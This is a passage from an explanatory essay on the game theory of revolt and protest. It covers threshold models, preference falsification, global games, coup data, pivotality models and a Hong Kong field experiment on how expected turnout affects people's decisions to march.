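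The objection is right about the logic. Assuming that b is greater than 1 explains nothing without independent evidence that it is. Holmstrom gave a similar warning about counting moral satisfaction as a private reward. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997) made a similar complaint about scholars who start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody should take part, and then add altruism, social norms or psychological benefits to "explain" why people do.

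But setting b to zero is an assumption about people's motives too. Whether revolt is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what people want, which Tullock's reasoning can't establish. If Salvadoran peasants valued an act of self-assertion more than the risk it carried, they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is fair to say so. Shadmehr himself notes that research traditions offer evidence for both kinds of psychological reward.

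Möller (2011), in *Gefangen im Dilemma?*, concludes that selective incentives, or private rewards for taking part, can turn revolution from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but only if somebody is willing to go first.

### Measuring the payoffs

Measuring motives requires at least some evidence of them that doesn't come from the decision to join. Otherwise, the researcher infers pride from the protest and then uses it to explain the protest. Wood interviewed both supporters and non-supporters of the guerrillas, which helps, but she did so during and after the war, when taking part may already have changed how people saw themselves. The sit-in survey has the same problem, since the students answered in 1962. Biggs points to a study of West Germany in the late 1980s that questioned the same people more than once. In that study, protest made people more optimistic, but optimism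 also made them more likely to protest later.

A motive has to be strong enough to change the game, and pride worth 0.9 leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact. People can sometimes estimate the risk they take. One volunteer for Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration campaign in Mississippi, estimated in his journal that he had a 2% chance of being killed. To compare that risk with his reward, we would need to know how much more risk he would have accepted to help achieve the result than to have others achieve it without him. Wood's interviews document pleasure in agency but don't measure it this way, and Bueno de Mesquita's γ is an assumption.

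Researchers can also test what each motive implies about who stays at home:

| If people join because of | They should be less willing to join when |
|---|---|
| Guilt about free riding | they think few others are making sacrifices |
| Reputation | nobody can find out who took part |
| Pleasure in helping to win | they expect defeat, even with a large crowd |
| Safety in numbers | the government can identify and punish everyone later |

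A large revolt that most people expect to fail would be especially useful for telling two motives apart. Guilt about abandoning others should still lead people to join it, but a desire to share in a victory should not.

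## How does a revolt go from nobody to nearly everybody?

Even if motives like these make revolt an assurance game, people can still get stuck in the equilibrium where nobody revolts. Whether they get stuck depends on what they see others doing or expect others to do.

### A crowd of one hundred

In the best-known theory of this kind, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, here the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

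If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but the two people waiting for two rioters see only one, and nobody else joins. The riot ends with one rioter, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

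In general, the share of people rioting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share rioting now. The riot stops growing once everyone whose threshold has been met is already rioting. Sudden jumps can happen even without a perfect ladder of thresholds. Suppose thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If most people's thresholds are close to the average, hardly anyone is willing to start. As the standard deviation (a measure of spread) increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

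Who is in the square also depends on chance. Granovetter considered a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds contain nobody who would riot alone. Another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody else who would join a lone rioter. So about half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, even though they all come from the same population.

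People with thresholds between 1 and 99 have assurance-game payoffs with different break-even points, while the person who will riot alone is playing the privileged game. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma has no threshold, because they won't join a crowd of any size. Threshold models therefore assume strategic complements, meaning that people are more willing to join when more others do. The models can show how a revolt might spread or stall under that assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

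Granovetter also assumes that rioters never make mistakes about their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes join too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%. Thresholds followed the bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds of 100, and the other crowds stalled. With errors, nearly all the crowds of that size reached full participation within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while crowds of ten remained unpredictable.

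The errors help because someone who joins too early can fill the gap that stopped the others, and a large crowd has more people who might make that mistake. This may be too optimistic for dictatorships, because the simulated rioters can drop out without penalty, while a real person who joins too early may be in prison before anyone else reacts.

### Acting on expectations

In the altered crowd, everybody rioting is still an equilibrium. If all 100 were in the street, each would see 99 others and nobody would want to leave. The crowd doesn't reach that equilibrium because the two people with thresholds of 2 are waiting for each other. If either started rioting, the other would see two rioters and join, and everyone else would follow. Either might take the risk if they knew the other's threshold, but people in a crowd rarely know this about one another.

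The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf proposed a model that combines thresholds with beliefs. People in it can act on the number of rioters they expect, without waiting to see a crowd. Suppose everyone in the altered crowd expects at least ten others to riot. The eleven people with thresholds of 10 or less riot at once, and the rest follow. If everyone expects only one rioter, only one person riots. Both outcomes are equilibria for the same people with the same thresholds.

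Vanderschraaf was trying to resolve an inconsistency. Political theorists who applied game theory to life without government had concluded that war was inevitable, even if everyone preferred peace. Others who applied threshold models to revolution had concluded that a successful revolution was possible. The two problems have much the same structure, so the difference came largely from the choice of model. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring that a revolt is a particular game just from the fact that everyone would gain from it.

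### Hidden discontent

People who dislike a dictatorship have good reason to keep their thresholds secret. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used "preference falsification" to mean publicly supporting something other than what one would choose in a secret ballot. If enough people do this, a hated government looks popular even to its opponents.

In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Supporters of each side give one another company, help and a sense of importance, and these rewards grow as the side gains supporters. People also dislike betraying their convictions, so those who most want change switch to the opposition first. Each switch makes the opposition more attractive to the next person.

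In one of Kuran's examples, support for the opposition can settle at either zero or 80%. It falls to zero if people expect it to be below 50%, and rises to 80% if they expect it to be above 50%. A second example could describe the same society after money from abroad lets the opposition offer its supporters more. The tipping point is then only 20%, and any expectation above that leads to unanimous support. An outsider would notice no difference between the two societies, since everyone in both still publicly supports the government.

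Discontent can also grow without any visible effect. In another example, a fifth of the population agrees completely with the opposition, but nobody admits it as long as each expects the others to keep quiet. Kuran cited a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Tullock also expected misery to be a poor predictor of revolt, so this finding doesn't favour either theory.

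Kuran's main evidence is that major revolutions surprised nearly everybody. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would suppress the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. In 1917, two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsarina wrote that the demonstrators would probably all stay home if the weather were very cold.

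Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. People had hidden their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

These surprises fit Kuran's theory but don't establish it. Observers would also be surprised if people's real opinions changed quickly, or if soldiers refused to shoot. It is hard to find out afterwards what people had privately wanted. By Kuran's reasoning, people have as much cause to misstate their views after a revolution as before it, because the opposition is now the side that can reward and punish them.

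Kuran agreed with Tullock that the public benefit does not directly affect people's decisions to join a revolt. In Kuran's model, people wait for one another because a larger opposition offers its members greater private benefits. They can therefore face an assurance problem even if they accept the free-rider argument about the public benefit.

Apolte (2016), in *Autocrats, Winning Coalitions, and Mass Revolts*, gives a simple formula for the tipping point. His protesters enjoy defying the government, but only if others defy it too. Let c be the cost that the government imposes on each protester, and let a measure how deprived people feel overall. The share of people whom everyone must expect to protest is then

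c / (2a − c).

If a is 1, the tipping point is one third when c is 0.5, two thirds when c is 0.8, and 100% when c is 1. Greater deprivation lowers the tipping point, but protest still dies out until some event pushes expectations past it.

### Who goes first?

Sometimes nobody is willing to start. Macy and Evtushenko give the example of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. These people are much keener to act than Granovetter's crowd, whose average threshold was 49.5, but they all wait for someone else to throw the first rock.

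Leeson (2010), in *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, distinguishes this first-mover problem from the participation problem that Tullock raised. He studied eighteenth-century merchant sailors who wanted to overthrow abusive captains. A captain was especially keen to punish the ringleader, and the first name on a list of demands was an obvious suspect. The sailors therefore signed in a circle, known as a round robin, so that nobody could tell who had signed first.

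Suppose a captain will punish one of twenty signatories, and each sailor would pay 100 shillings to avoid being that person. On an ordinary list, the first to sign expects to lose 100 shillings and the other nineteen expect to lose nothing. In a circle, each has a one-in-twenty chance of punishment, so expects to lose 5 shillings. If each sailor values taking part in a successful protest at 10 shillings, nobody will want to sign the list first, but everyone will be willing to sign the circle.

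The circle spreads the risk of punishment so that no one person bears all of it, though it doesn't reduce the total punishment. It works only if the captain doesn't see the paper too early, since a circle with only one name on it doesn't protect the signer. Leeson argues that round robins also helped with the participation problem by aligning individual sailors' interests.

A ship's crew could pass around a single sheet of paper, and a captain who locked up everyone who signed it would have had nobody to sail the ship, but a government can often arrest everyone who signs a petition and carry on. Larger revolts often start with a vanguard, a committed group that acts before the general public. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a vanguard uses violence to change people's beliefs about how widespread anti-government feeling is.

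The most committed people may not be the most persuasive, however. *Vanguards in Revolution* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) finds that more radical vanguards revolt more readily but attract fewer followers. This may be because people learn less about whether conditions are good from the revolt of someone who would have revolted under almost any conditions than from the revolt of someone cautious.

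### The global game

In the theories described so far, the outcome depends on starting conditions, such as how many rioters people can already see or how many they expect. Another approach, the global game, tries to derive people's expectations from their circumstances. It is a coordination game in which each person has slightly different private information, and these differences often leave only one equilibrium.

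Shadmehr sets out the standard version for revolts. A very large number of people decide at the same time whether to join. The revolt succeeds if the share who join is greater than q. Joining costs a person c, and anyone who takes part in a successful revolt gets a reward of b, such as pride in having helped to win:

| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | b − c | −c |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

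The table leaves out the public benefit of the regime's fall, because one person's choice has no effect on whether they receive it.

Suppose b is 10, q is 0.8, and everyone has a cost of 5 and knows that everyone else does too. This is an ordinary assurance game, in which each person gains 5 if everybody joins and a lone rebel loses 5.

Now suppose that each person's cost is the sum of a common part, such as how violent the police are likely to be, and a small personal difference. People know only their own total. Someone with a cost of 5 can infer that other people's costs are close to 5, but not whether most are higher or lower.

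In equilibrium, people join if their cost is below some cutoff, and a person whose cost is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying at home. The people who join are those with lower costs than this person. If the person knows nothing else about the common part, they have no reason to think that their own cost ranks high or low in the population. The share of people with lower costs is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The revolt succeeds if that share is above q, which has a probability of 1 − q, so joining brings an average reward of b(1 − q). The person is indifferent when their cost equals that reward, so the cutoff is

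c* = b(1 − q).

With b at 10 and q at 0.8, the cutoff is 10 × 0.2, or 2. If the common cost is 5 and nearly everyone's own cost is within 0.1 of it, nearly everyone stays at home, even though each would gain about 5 if they all joined. Nearly everyone also stays at home if the common cost is 2.2, but if it falls to 1.8, nearly everyone joins. A small fall in the common cost can therefore take a revolt from almost nobody to almost everybody, even if what people want from the revolution stays the same.

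The number of people the revolt needs also makes a big difference. If it needed only 20% of the population instead of 80%, the cutoff would be 8, so people with a cost of 5 would join.

The result depends on b, the reward for taking part in a successful revolt. If b is zero, the cutoff is zero, and only people who enjoy revolting enough to outweigh the danger join. So the global game predicts which equilibrium of an assurance game people will reach, but it assumes that they are playing an assurance game.

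### Why only one equilibrium is left

Tiny differences in costs can eliminate an equilibrium because they let us work inwards from people whose choices are obvious.

With the same numbers, anyone whose cost is above 10 will stay at home, because their cost would exceed the reward even if success were certain. Someone whose cost is exactly 10 will stay at home too. Since everyone with a higher cost is staying at home, the revolt can succeed only if more than 80% of people have lower costs than this person, and the chance of that is 20%. Joining therefore brings an average reward of at most 2, at a cost of 10. People with costs slightly below 10 are in nearly the same position, so they also stay at home. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly lower costs, and so on down to a cost of 2, where a 20% chance of getting 10 is just worth it.

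At the other extreme, people with costs below zero would revolt even if they were alone. Someone with a cost of zero therefore knows there is at least a 20% chance that more than 80% of people will join. The average reward for joining is then at least 2, so this person joins, and so do people with slightly higher costs. This reasoning also stops at a cost of 2, so everyone with a cost below 2 joins and everyone with a cost above 2 stays at home.

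The argument from below requires that some people might revolt alone. In Bueno de Mesquita's model nobody would, because joining a failed revolt always brings a loss, however much a person hates the government. The argument therefore has no first step, so the model keeps an equilibrium in which nobody revolts.

People's private information must also be precise enough compared with public information. Suppose a trusted newspaper reports that the common cost is 1.5. Someone whose own cost is 2 will suspect that most people have lower costs, and will no longer think every turnout is equally likely. If public information is precise enough, the game can have several equilibria again.

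The model also assumes that everyone decides at once, so nobody can wait and watch as Granovetter's rioters do. The step-by-step elimination also demands a lot of reasoning. People can skip it by acting as though every turnout were equally likely, but whether they do is an empirical question. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, cite laboratory work by Heinemann (2024) that found only limited support for the theory's predictions. They also cite Helland and colleagues (2021), who found that models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often fit better.

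### Estimates from coups

Baker and colleagues also tried to estimate a global game from records of coup attempts in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of the 10,764 country-years (one country in one year), 839 had at least one coup attempt, and in 376 of those a coup succeeded.

Their model has two stages. First, a coup attempt occurs if potential participants would benefit from its success. Each of them then receives a private estimate of the regime's strength, meaning the share of potential participants needed to bring it down, and joins if the estimate is low enough. A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. When private estimates are nearly exact, coups succeed against regimes whose strength is below b / (1 + b). For example, if the gain from success is four times the loss from failure, a coup will defeat any regime that fewer than 80% of potential participants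 could bring down.

The records don't include the number of participants, so Baker and colleagues inferred participation from how the data classify each coup. They assumed that coups classified as conspiratorial attracted less than 10% of potential participants, and that those classified as popular attracted more than 90%. The outcomes were:

| Inferred participation | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
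| Weak (conspiratorial) | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Strong (popular) | 11 | 71 |

Coups with broad support succeeded 87% of the time, as we would expect if success depends on how many people join. But all 198 conspiratorial coups failed, which is suspicious. The classification may partly reflect how an attempt ended, since a plot that collapses early has no chance to attract wider support.

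Coup attempts were less common in countries that were richer, faster-growing or more democratic, and under regimes that had lasted longer. In a simulation based on the estimates, making every country more democratic by one standard deviation reduced the number of coups by about 7%. Giving potential participants more reliable information hardly changed how many coups occurred or succeeded, but it reduced the number of popular coups that failed from three to about one. This fits the idea that better information helps people avoid joining attempts that will fail, but a difference of two coups is very little evidence.

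These estimates can't be used to test whether real plotters face only one equilibrium, because the method assumes they do. The results are at least consistent with that assumption. In this version of the model, there is a single equilibrium only if the standard deviation of the errors in people's private estimates is below about 2.5, on a scale where the standard deviation of regime strength is 1. The estimated value was typically about 1.75.

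The treatment of years without a coup attempt is a more serious limitation. In the model, an attempt occurs whenever potential participants would benefit from success, so a year without one must be a year in which they wouldn't have benefited. This excludes the situation that an assurance game is supposed to explain, in which many people want to overthrow the government but each is waiting for the others. The same assumption means that weakening a regime can make coup attempts more likely to succeed but can't make them more frequent.

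Even with better data, coups would be an imperfect guide to mass revolt. Coup participants are often officers, the kind of insiders Tullock expected to act out of self-interest. If officers are playing an assurance game, it doesn't follow that a shopkeeper with no prospect of office is playing one too. Kuran explicitly excluded coups from his theory if they merely replace the leaders and the public takes no part.

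Still, mass revolts and coups can affect each other. Apolte argues that a dictator falls only when the officials who control the army and police withdraw their loyalty, and that a public revolt can give them the opportunity. In 1989, Chinese security forces shot at protesters in Beijing, while East German forces prepared to do the same later that year but then declined. Baker and colleagues found that coup attempts were more common after years with more protests. This is consistent with Apolte's argument, but the same grievances could have caused both the protests and the coup attempts.

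## Can the same revolt be both?

Theories that treat revolt as an assurance game usually include a private reward for people who helped to win. Shadmehr's 2021 model has no such reward, so people join only if their own participation is likely enough to decide the result. This motive alone can produce free riding in one revolt and a need for assurance in another.

### The chance of making the difference

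Suppose you and ten other people want to drive out a corrupt official, and it takes four people to do it. Your participation decides the result only if exactly three of the others join. If each of them joins independently with probability p, the chance of that is

120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷,

where 120 is the number of ways to pick three people out of ten. If it takes nine people, exactly eight of the others must join, and the chance is 45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)².

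| Chance that each other person joins | Your chance of being pivotal if it takes four | Your chance of being pivotal if it takes nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 30% |

The attempt will probably fail even with your help if the others are unlikely to join, and will probably succeed without you if they are very likely to join. Your chance of being pivotal is highest when p equals the share of the others who must join, which is 30% in one case and 80% in the other.

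Suppose that getting rid of the official is worth $1,000 to you and that joining costs you $100, so you should join if your chance of being pivotal is above 10%. You then hear that the others are keener than you thought, and p goes from 20% to 60%. Although your motives are the same, you switch from joining to staying at home if the job takes four people, and from staying at home to joining if it takes nine.

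Even the harder task, which takes nine people, is not a pure assurance game. If you were sure that all ten others would join, you would stay at home, because they would win without you. You would want to join when everyone else did only if the task took all eleven people. When it takes nine, people's decisions to join are strategic complements while they expect too few participants, and strategic substitutes once they expect too many.

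Shadmehr built the model partly to explain a Hong Kong experiment reported in *Protests as strategic games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019). People who learned that more others planned to join one of the city's annual 1 July marches became less likely to go themselves. Shadmehr argues that the march's aims were modest, such as denouncing the city's chief executive and keeping the movement alive, so a fairly small turnout could achieve them. His example of a hard goal is the overthrow of the Shah of Iran.

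### How much cost people will accept

Real people don't know p, so Shadmehr uses the set-up of the standard global game. Each person's cost has a common part and a personal part, and people join if their own total cost is below a cutoff.

As before, someone whose cost is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how it ranks. If the revolt needs four people out of eleven, this person is pivotal only if theirs is the fourth-lowest cost, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. If it needs nine, theirs must be the ninth-lowest, and the chance is again 1 in 11. With N other citizens, the chance is 1/(1 + N), whatever share of them the revolt needs. If u(N) is what success is worth to each citizen, the cutoff is

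c* = u(N) / (1 + N).

For the eleven people above, that is $1,000 divided by 11, or about $91.

If citizens are selfish, u(N) stays the same as the population grows, and the cutoff shrinks towards zero. If they also care about one another, u(N) is b₀ + b₁N, where b₀ is a citizen's own gain and b₁ is the value they put on one other person's, and the cutoff approaches b₁ instead. With the earlier figures of $100,000 for b₀ and $1,000 for b₁, the cutoffs are:

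| Population | Cutoff if citizens are selfish | Cutoff if they care about one another |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $9,091 | $10,000 |
| 1,001 | $100 | $1,099 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 |

This works only if concern for others grows in proportion to their number. If it grew with the square root of the population, the cutoff in a country of a million would be about $1.10, and almost nobody would take a serious risk. Shadmehr considers the proportional version more natural because it means valuing each fellow citizen's gain at a fixed fraction of one's own. He also quotes Abraham Keteltas, who told American revolutionaries in a 1777 sermon that they were contending for "the happiness of millions yet unborn". Preachers evidently thought such appeals worked, but we can't learn from a sermon whether listeners cared a thousand times as much about a million people as about a thousand.

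### Where free riding gives way to coordination

The cutoff is the same for easy and hard revolts, but people at the cutoff react differently when others become more willing to join.

If a revolt needs 80% of citizens, someone at the cutoff is pivotal only when most other people have lower costs, so their own circumstances must be unusually bad. If everyone else becomes willing to bear slightly higher costs, turnout can reach exactly 80% even when the person's circumstances are less unusual, so they are more likely to be pivotal. If the revolt needs only 30%, someone at the cutoff is pivotal only when their circumstances are unusually good. If everyone else becomes willing to bear higher costs, those circumstances must be even better, so the person is less likely to be pivotal.

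The effect can be large. Suppose personal differences in cost follow a bell curve, the population is large, and everyone else becomes willing to bear an extra cost of half a standard deviation. For someone at the old cutoff, the chance of being pivotal rises by about a third if the revolt needs 80% of citizens to join, and falls by about a third if it needs 30%. With a bell curve, citizens' choices are substitutes in equilibrium when the revolt needs less than 50%, and complements when it needs more.

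A line at 50% is awkward because few revolutions involve anything like half of a country. If the share refers to the whole population, nearly all revolutions fall on the free-riding side, probably including Iran's. Shadmehr's reading of Iran can still be right if the relevant population is smaller, such as the people who would consider protesting. The line also moves below 50% if a minority of citizens face much higher costs than the rest. But nobody can observe the share a revolt needs, so it is easy to call a goal modest after seeing people free ride.

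### Why a stronger regime might be likelier to fall

So far, people at the cutoff have had no idea how their costs compare with other people's. Suppose instead that everyone knows roughly what the common part of the cost is likely to be. Someone whose cost is well above that level will suspect that they have been unlucky and that most others face lower costs. They will then expect a high turnout, so they are more likely to be pivotal if only a high turnout can topple the regime.

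Citizens may therefore be more willing to revolt when it takes a larger share of them to overthrow the regime. Shadmehr calls this the strength of weak states, because a weak state can benefit when its opponents believe that others will bring it down without them.

In his numerical example there are 1,001 citizens. The common part of the cost averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the personal part has a standard deviation of 0.6. Success is worth about 1 for each citizen in the country. If the revolt needs 60% of citizens, someone at the cutoff has about a 1 in 870 chance of being pivotal, and the cutoff is about 1.15. If it needs 80%, the chance is about 1 in 610, and the cutoff rises to about 1.65. Citizens' greater willingness to join more than offsets the larger number needed, so the probability that the regime falls rises from about 84% to 87%.

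This is a small rise for a regime that was already likely to fall. The example also describes an unusually rebellious country. With a common cost of zero, half the citizens would enjoy protesting enough to do it alone. The result shows that a stronger regime can be in more danger, but gives little reason to think that this happens often.

The reversal also depends on what people know beforehand. If they have almost no prior information about the common cost, the chance of being pivotal at the cutoff returns to 1/(1 + N), whatever share the revolt needs. A stronger regime then doesn't make anyone more willing to join, so it is less likely to fall. Even with good prior information, the reversal happens only for some combinations of costs and benefits.

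### When the most willing stay at home

The model needs personal differences in cost to be fairly large. Otherwise, people can infer too much about others from their own situation.

In another of Shadmehr's examples, a citizen has 100 fellow citizens and is pivotal if exactly 75 of them join. Success is worth 100, and everyone else joins if their cost is below 1. When personal differences in cost are small, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a citizen with a cost of 0.8 thinks the result could be close. The benefit times the chance of being pivotal is about 1.2, which exceeds the cost, so this citizen joins. A citizen with a cost of 0.4 infers that nearly everyone else has a low cost too, and that the revolt will succeed easily. Joining is then worth about 0.3, less than the cost, so this citizen stays home.

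The people with less to lose are then free riding on people with more to lose, so a rule of joining when your cost is below some cutoff can't be an equilibrium. If the standard deviation is 0.4 instead, someone with a cost of 0.4 is less sure about the others. Joining is worth about 0.9 to them, and the cutoff rule is an equilibrium again. Too much precision in private information therefore rules out the cutoff equilibrium here, whereas in the standard global game precise information helps to leave a single equilibrium.

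Costs must also have a common part that people are unsure about. If people's costs were independent, anyone in a large country could predict turnout almost exactly, and the chance of being pivotal would be close to zero unless the predicted turnout was very close to the number needed.

Some of these difficulties come from the sharp line between success and failure. In Gieczewski and Kocak's *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (2023), the chance of success rises smoothly with turnout, and citizens care somewhat about one another. People become more willing to join as others do if each extra protester adds more to the chance of success than the one before, and less willing if each adds less. In the first case, very precise private information causes no trouble.

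Gieczewski and Kocak also found that people can put off a protest because they expect another one later. In one example, citizens have six chances to protest under identical conditions, and a mass protest has a 50% chance of bringing down the regime. They protest at the first chance and, if the regime survives, at the fourth and sixth. They skip the fifth because they expect to protest at the sixth, even though they would be better off at that point if there were no sixth chance and they had to act at once. So protests at different times can be substitutes even when the people within each protest are complements.

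### Growing through several games

Heckathorn argued in 1996 that no single game describes collective action, and that the game depends on how much people value the result and how their contributions add up. In *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, Centola (2013) defines a person's payoff in such a model as the value of what people achieve, minus the cost of contributing if that person contributes.

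Suppose two people can each contribute at a cost of 4, and whatever they achieve benefits both. Going first is worthwhile if one person alone can achieve more than 4, and going second is worthwhile if the second contribution adds more than 4.

| Value to each if one contributes | Value to each if both contribute | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 6 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 6 | Chicken |
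| 5 | 10 | Privileged game |
| 1.5 | 3 | Altruist's dilemma |

In the first three rows, the full result is worth the same, but one person alone can achieve half, very little or most of it, depending on the row. In the last two rows, one person alone can achieve half, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the full result is worth more than before in one row and less in the other.

In the altruist's dilemma, both people are better off if neither contributes. Heckathorn gives the example of his relatives, who decided they were spending too much on presents for one another and drew names from a hat so that each adult would buy only one. A revolt is like this if life afterwards isn't worth what people go through to get there, because those who join for one another's sake then leave everybody worse off.

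If each contribution adds the same amount, the example is a prisoner's dilemma only when the full result is worth between 4 and 8. Oliver and Marwell, in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, make the same point about Heckathorn's model, where the prisoner's dilemma takes up a fairly small part of the range of possible games. They also point out that pioneers make it worthwhile for others to join when early contributions achieve little and later ones more, but let everyone else free ride when early contributions achieve most of the result.

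A single movement can start as a prisoner's dilemma and become an assurance game. The first few protesters may achieve almost nothing, the next few thousand a great deal, and the last few thousand very little. Centola simulated 1,000 people whose efforts added up in this way. At the start, nobody gained by contributing alone, and everyone was in a prisoner's dilemma. When people could agree to act in groups of eight, ten of them were in an assurance game, each willing to act if seven others would.

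Once such a group had acted, further contributions achieved more, and other people moved into the privileged game, where they would contribute regardless of what others did. After about half the population had joined, each new contribution achieved less. The remaining people moved towards the game of Chicken, and participation stopped short of 100%.

The size of the first group depends heavily on how much a larger population dilutes the benefit. When Centola assumed complete dilution, the group had to include half the population. With slightly less dilution, 0.2 on a scale where 1 means no dilution, it had to include only 7%. Political freedom is probably diluted very little, since one person's freedom of speech doesn't use up another's. But the simulated people could search without risk until they found seven partners, whereas under a dictatorship, asking the wrong person to join may be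 the most dangerous part of a revolt.

Heckathorn and Shadmehr both conclude that people want others to join them when they think the movement is too small, and are tempted to leave the work to others when they think it is large enough. But Heckathorn assumes that each contribution can achieve a little, while Shadmehr assumes that a contribution achieves nothing unless it decides the result.

### When an eager ally is a bad sign

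Even without free riding, people may become less willing to revolt as others become more willing, because they don't know whether life after the revolution will be better. In *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011) found that when people face this uncertainty, someone who is too willing to revolt can reduce others' incentive to join.

For example, suppose a revolt succeeds only if you and one other person both join, so neither of you can free ride. Compared with life today, the new order will be worth either 10 or −50 to each of you, and the two are initially equally likely. Each of you has private information about which it will be. That information is right 80% of the time, and yours points to 10. If you revolt alone, you lose 5.

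If the other person never revolts, joining loses you 5. If they revolt only when their own information is favourable, joining gains you 2.8 on average. But if they revolt regardless of their information, joining loses you 2 on average. You no longer risk revolting alone, but a cautious partner would often have stayed at home when the revolution was going to turn out badly, and you would have lost only 5 instead of 50.

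Shadmehr and Bernhardt later cited the Jacobins as an example of what such a check might prevent. The Jacobins helped make the French Revolution, which then destroyed many of them. The same uncertainty can reverse other familiar effects. In the 2011 model, less accurate information about the value of a revolution can make revolt more likely, and public signals from other citizens can make it less likely.

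This makes people's reactions harder to interpret. Someone who loses interest in a revolt after hearing that others are eager may expect it to succeed without them, or may be afraid of what will happen if it succeeds. Knowing whether the person still hopes the revolt will win would help tell these motives apart.

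## What happens when people learn how many others will protest?

In theory, news of a large crowd can bring people out or keep them at home. Most recent models of protest allow only the first effect. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik wrote in a 2016 review article that strategic complementarity "characterizes mass protests". Cantoni and colleagues quote this claim and then report an experiment that contradicts it.

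To find out whether expected turnout affects people's decisions to protest, researchers need to change the expectations of some people, picked at random, and see whether they behave differently from everyone else. Asking people what they expect and then watching who turns up isn't enough, because someone with many friends in a movement is likely both to march and to expect a big march, even if the size of the crowd makes no difference to their decision.

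### A march in Hong Kong

Cantoni and colleagues tested this before the march of 1 July 2016. A week beforehand, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the other respondents they thought planned to go, with a small bonus for accurate guesses. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students and asked all of them to predict how many would really go. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The results cover 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong and answered all three surveys.

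Students who had guessed 5% learned from the 17% figure that the march was more popular than they thought, while those who had guessed 40% learned that it was less popular. If students free ride, the first group should become less likely to march and the second more likely. Averaging the two groups could then make the information appear to have no effect. The researchers therefore analysed the 873 students who had guessed too low separately from the 361 who had guessed too high.

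Among students who had guessed too low, the figure raised the turnout they expected from about 8% of respondents to 13%. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered expected turnout from about 28% to 19%. The published percentages imply these numbers of marchers:

| | Did not receive the figure | Received the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Had guessed too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
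| Had guessed too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more of the others would protest than they had thought became less likely to protest themselves, by an estimated 2.1 percentage points (first row; 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 0.2). Those who learned that fewer would protest became more likely to, by an estimated 6.4 points (second row; interval from 2.7 to 10.0).

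Only 37 students marched, so the result depends on the choices of very few people. (The march drew about 26,000 people, while the students had expected more than 140,000. A bookseller who was due to lead it withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety.) Still, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the information had made no difference, about 6 of the 19 marchers in the second row should have come from the group that didn't receive it, but only one did. A split that lopsided in this direction would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

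The students reported their own attendance, and some may have lied. To check their honesty about politics, the researchers asked some of them sensitive questions directly. Others said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The two methods gave similar results for support for Hong Kong's independence, a more radical position than joining a legal march. They differed only on violence, which 22% supported when asked directly and about 39% supported according to the list method. Lying also seems unlikely to explain the pattern in reported attendance, because students trying to please the researchers or fit in would be more likely to claim to have marched after learning that marching was popular.

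The result fits neither of the simplest theories. In Granovetter's model, raising expected turnout from 8% to 13% brings out people whose thresholds lie between those figures and drives nobody away. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, students would have stayed at home whatever figure they saw. The students whose decisions depended on the figure were willing to march only if they expected few others to, as people are in Chicken.

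### Why would a bigger crowd keep people at home?

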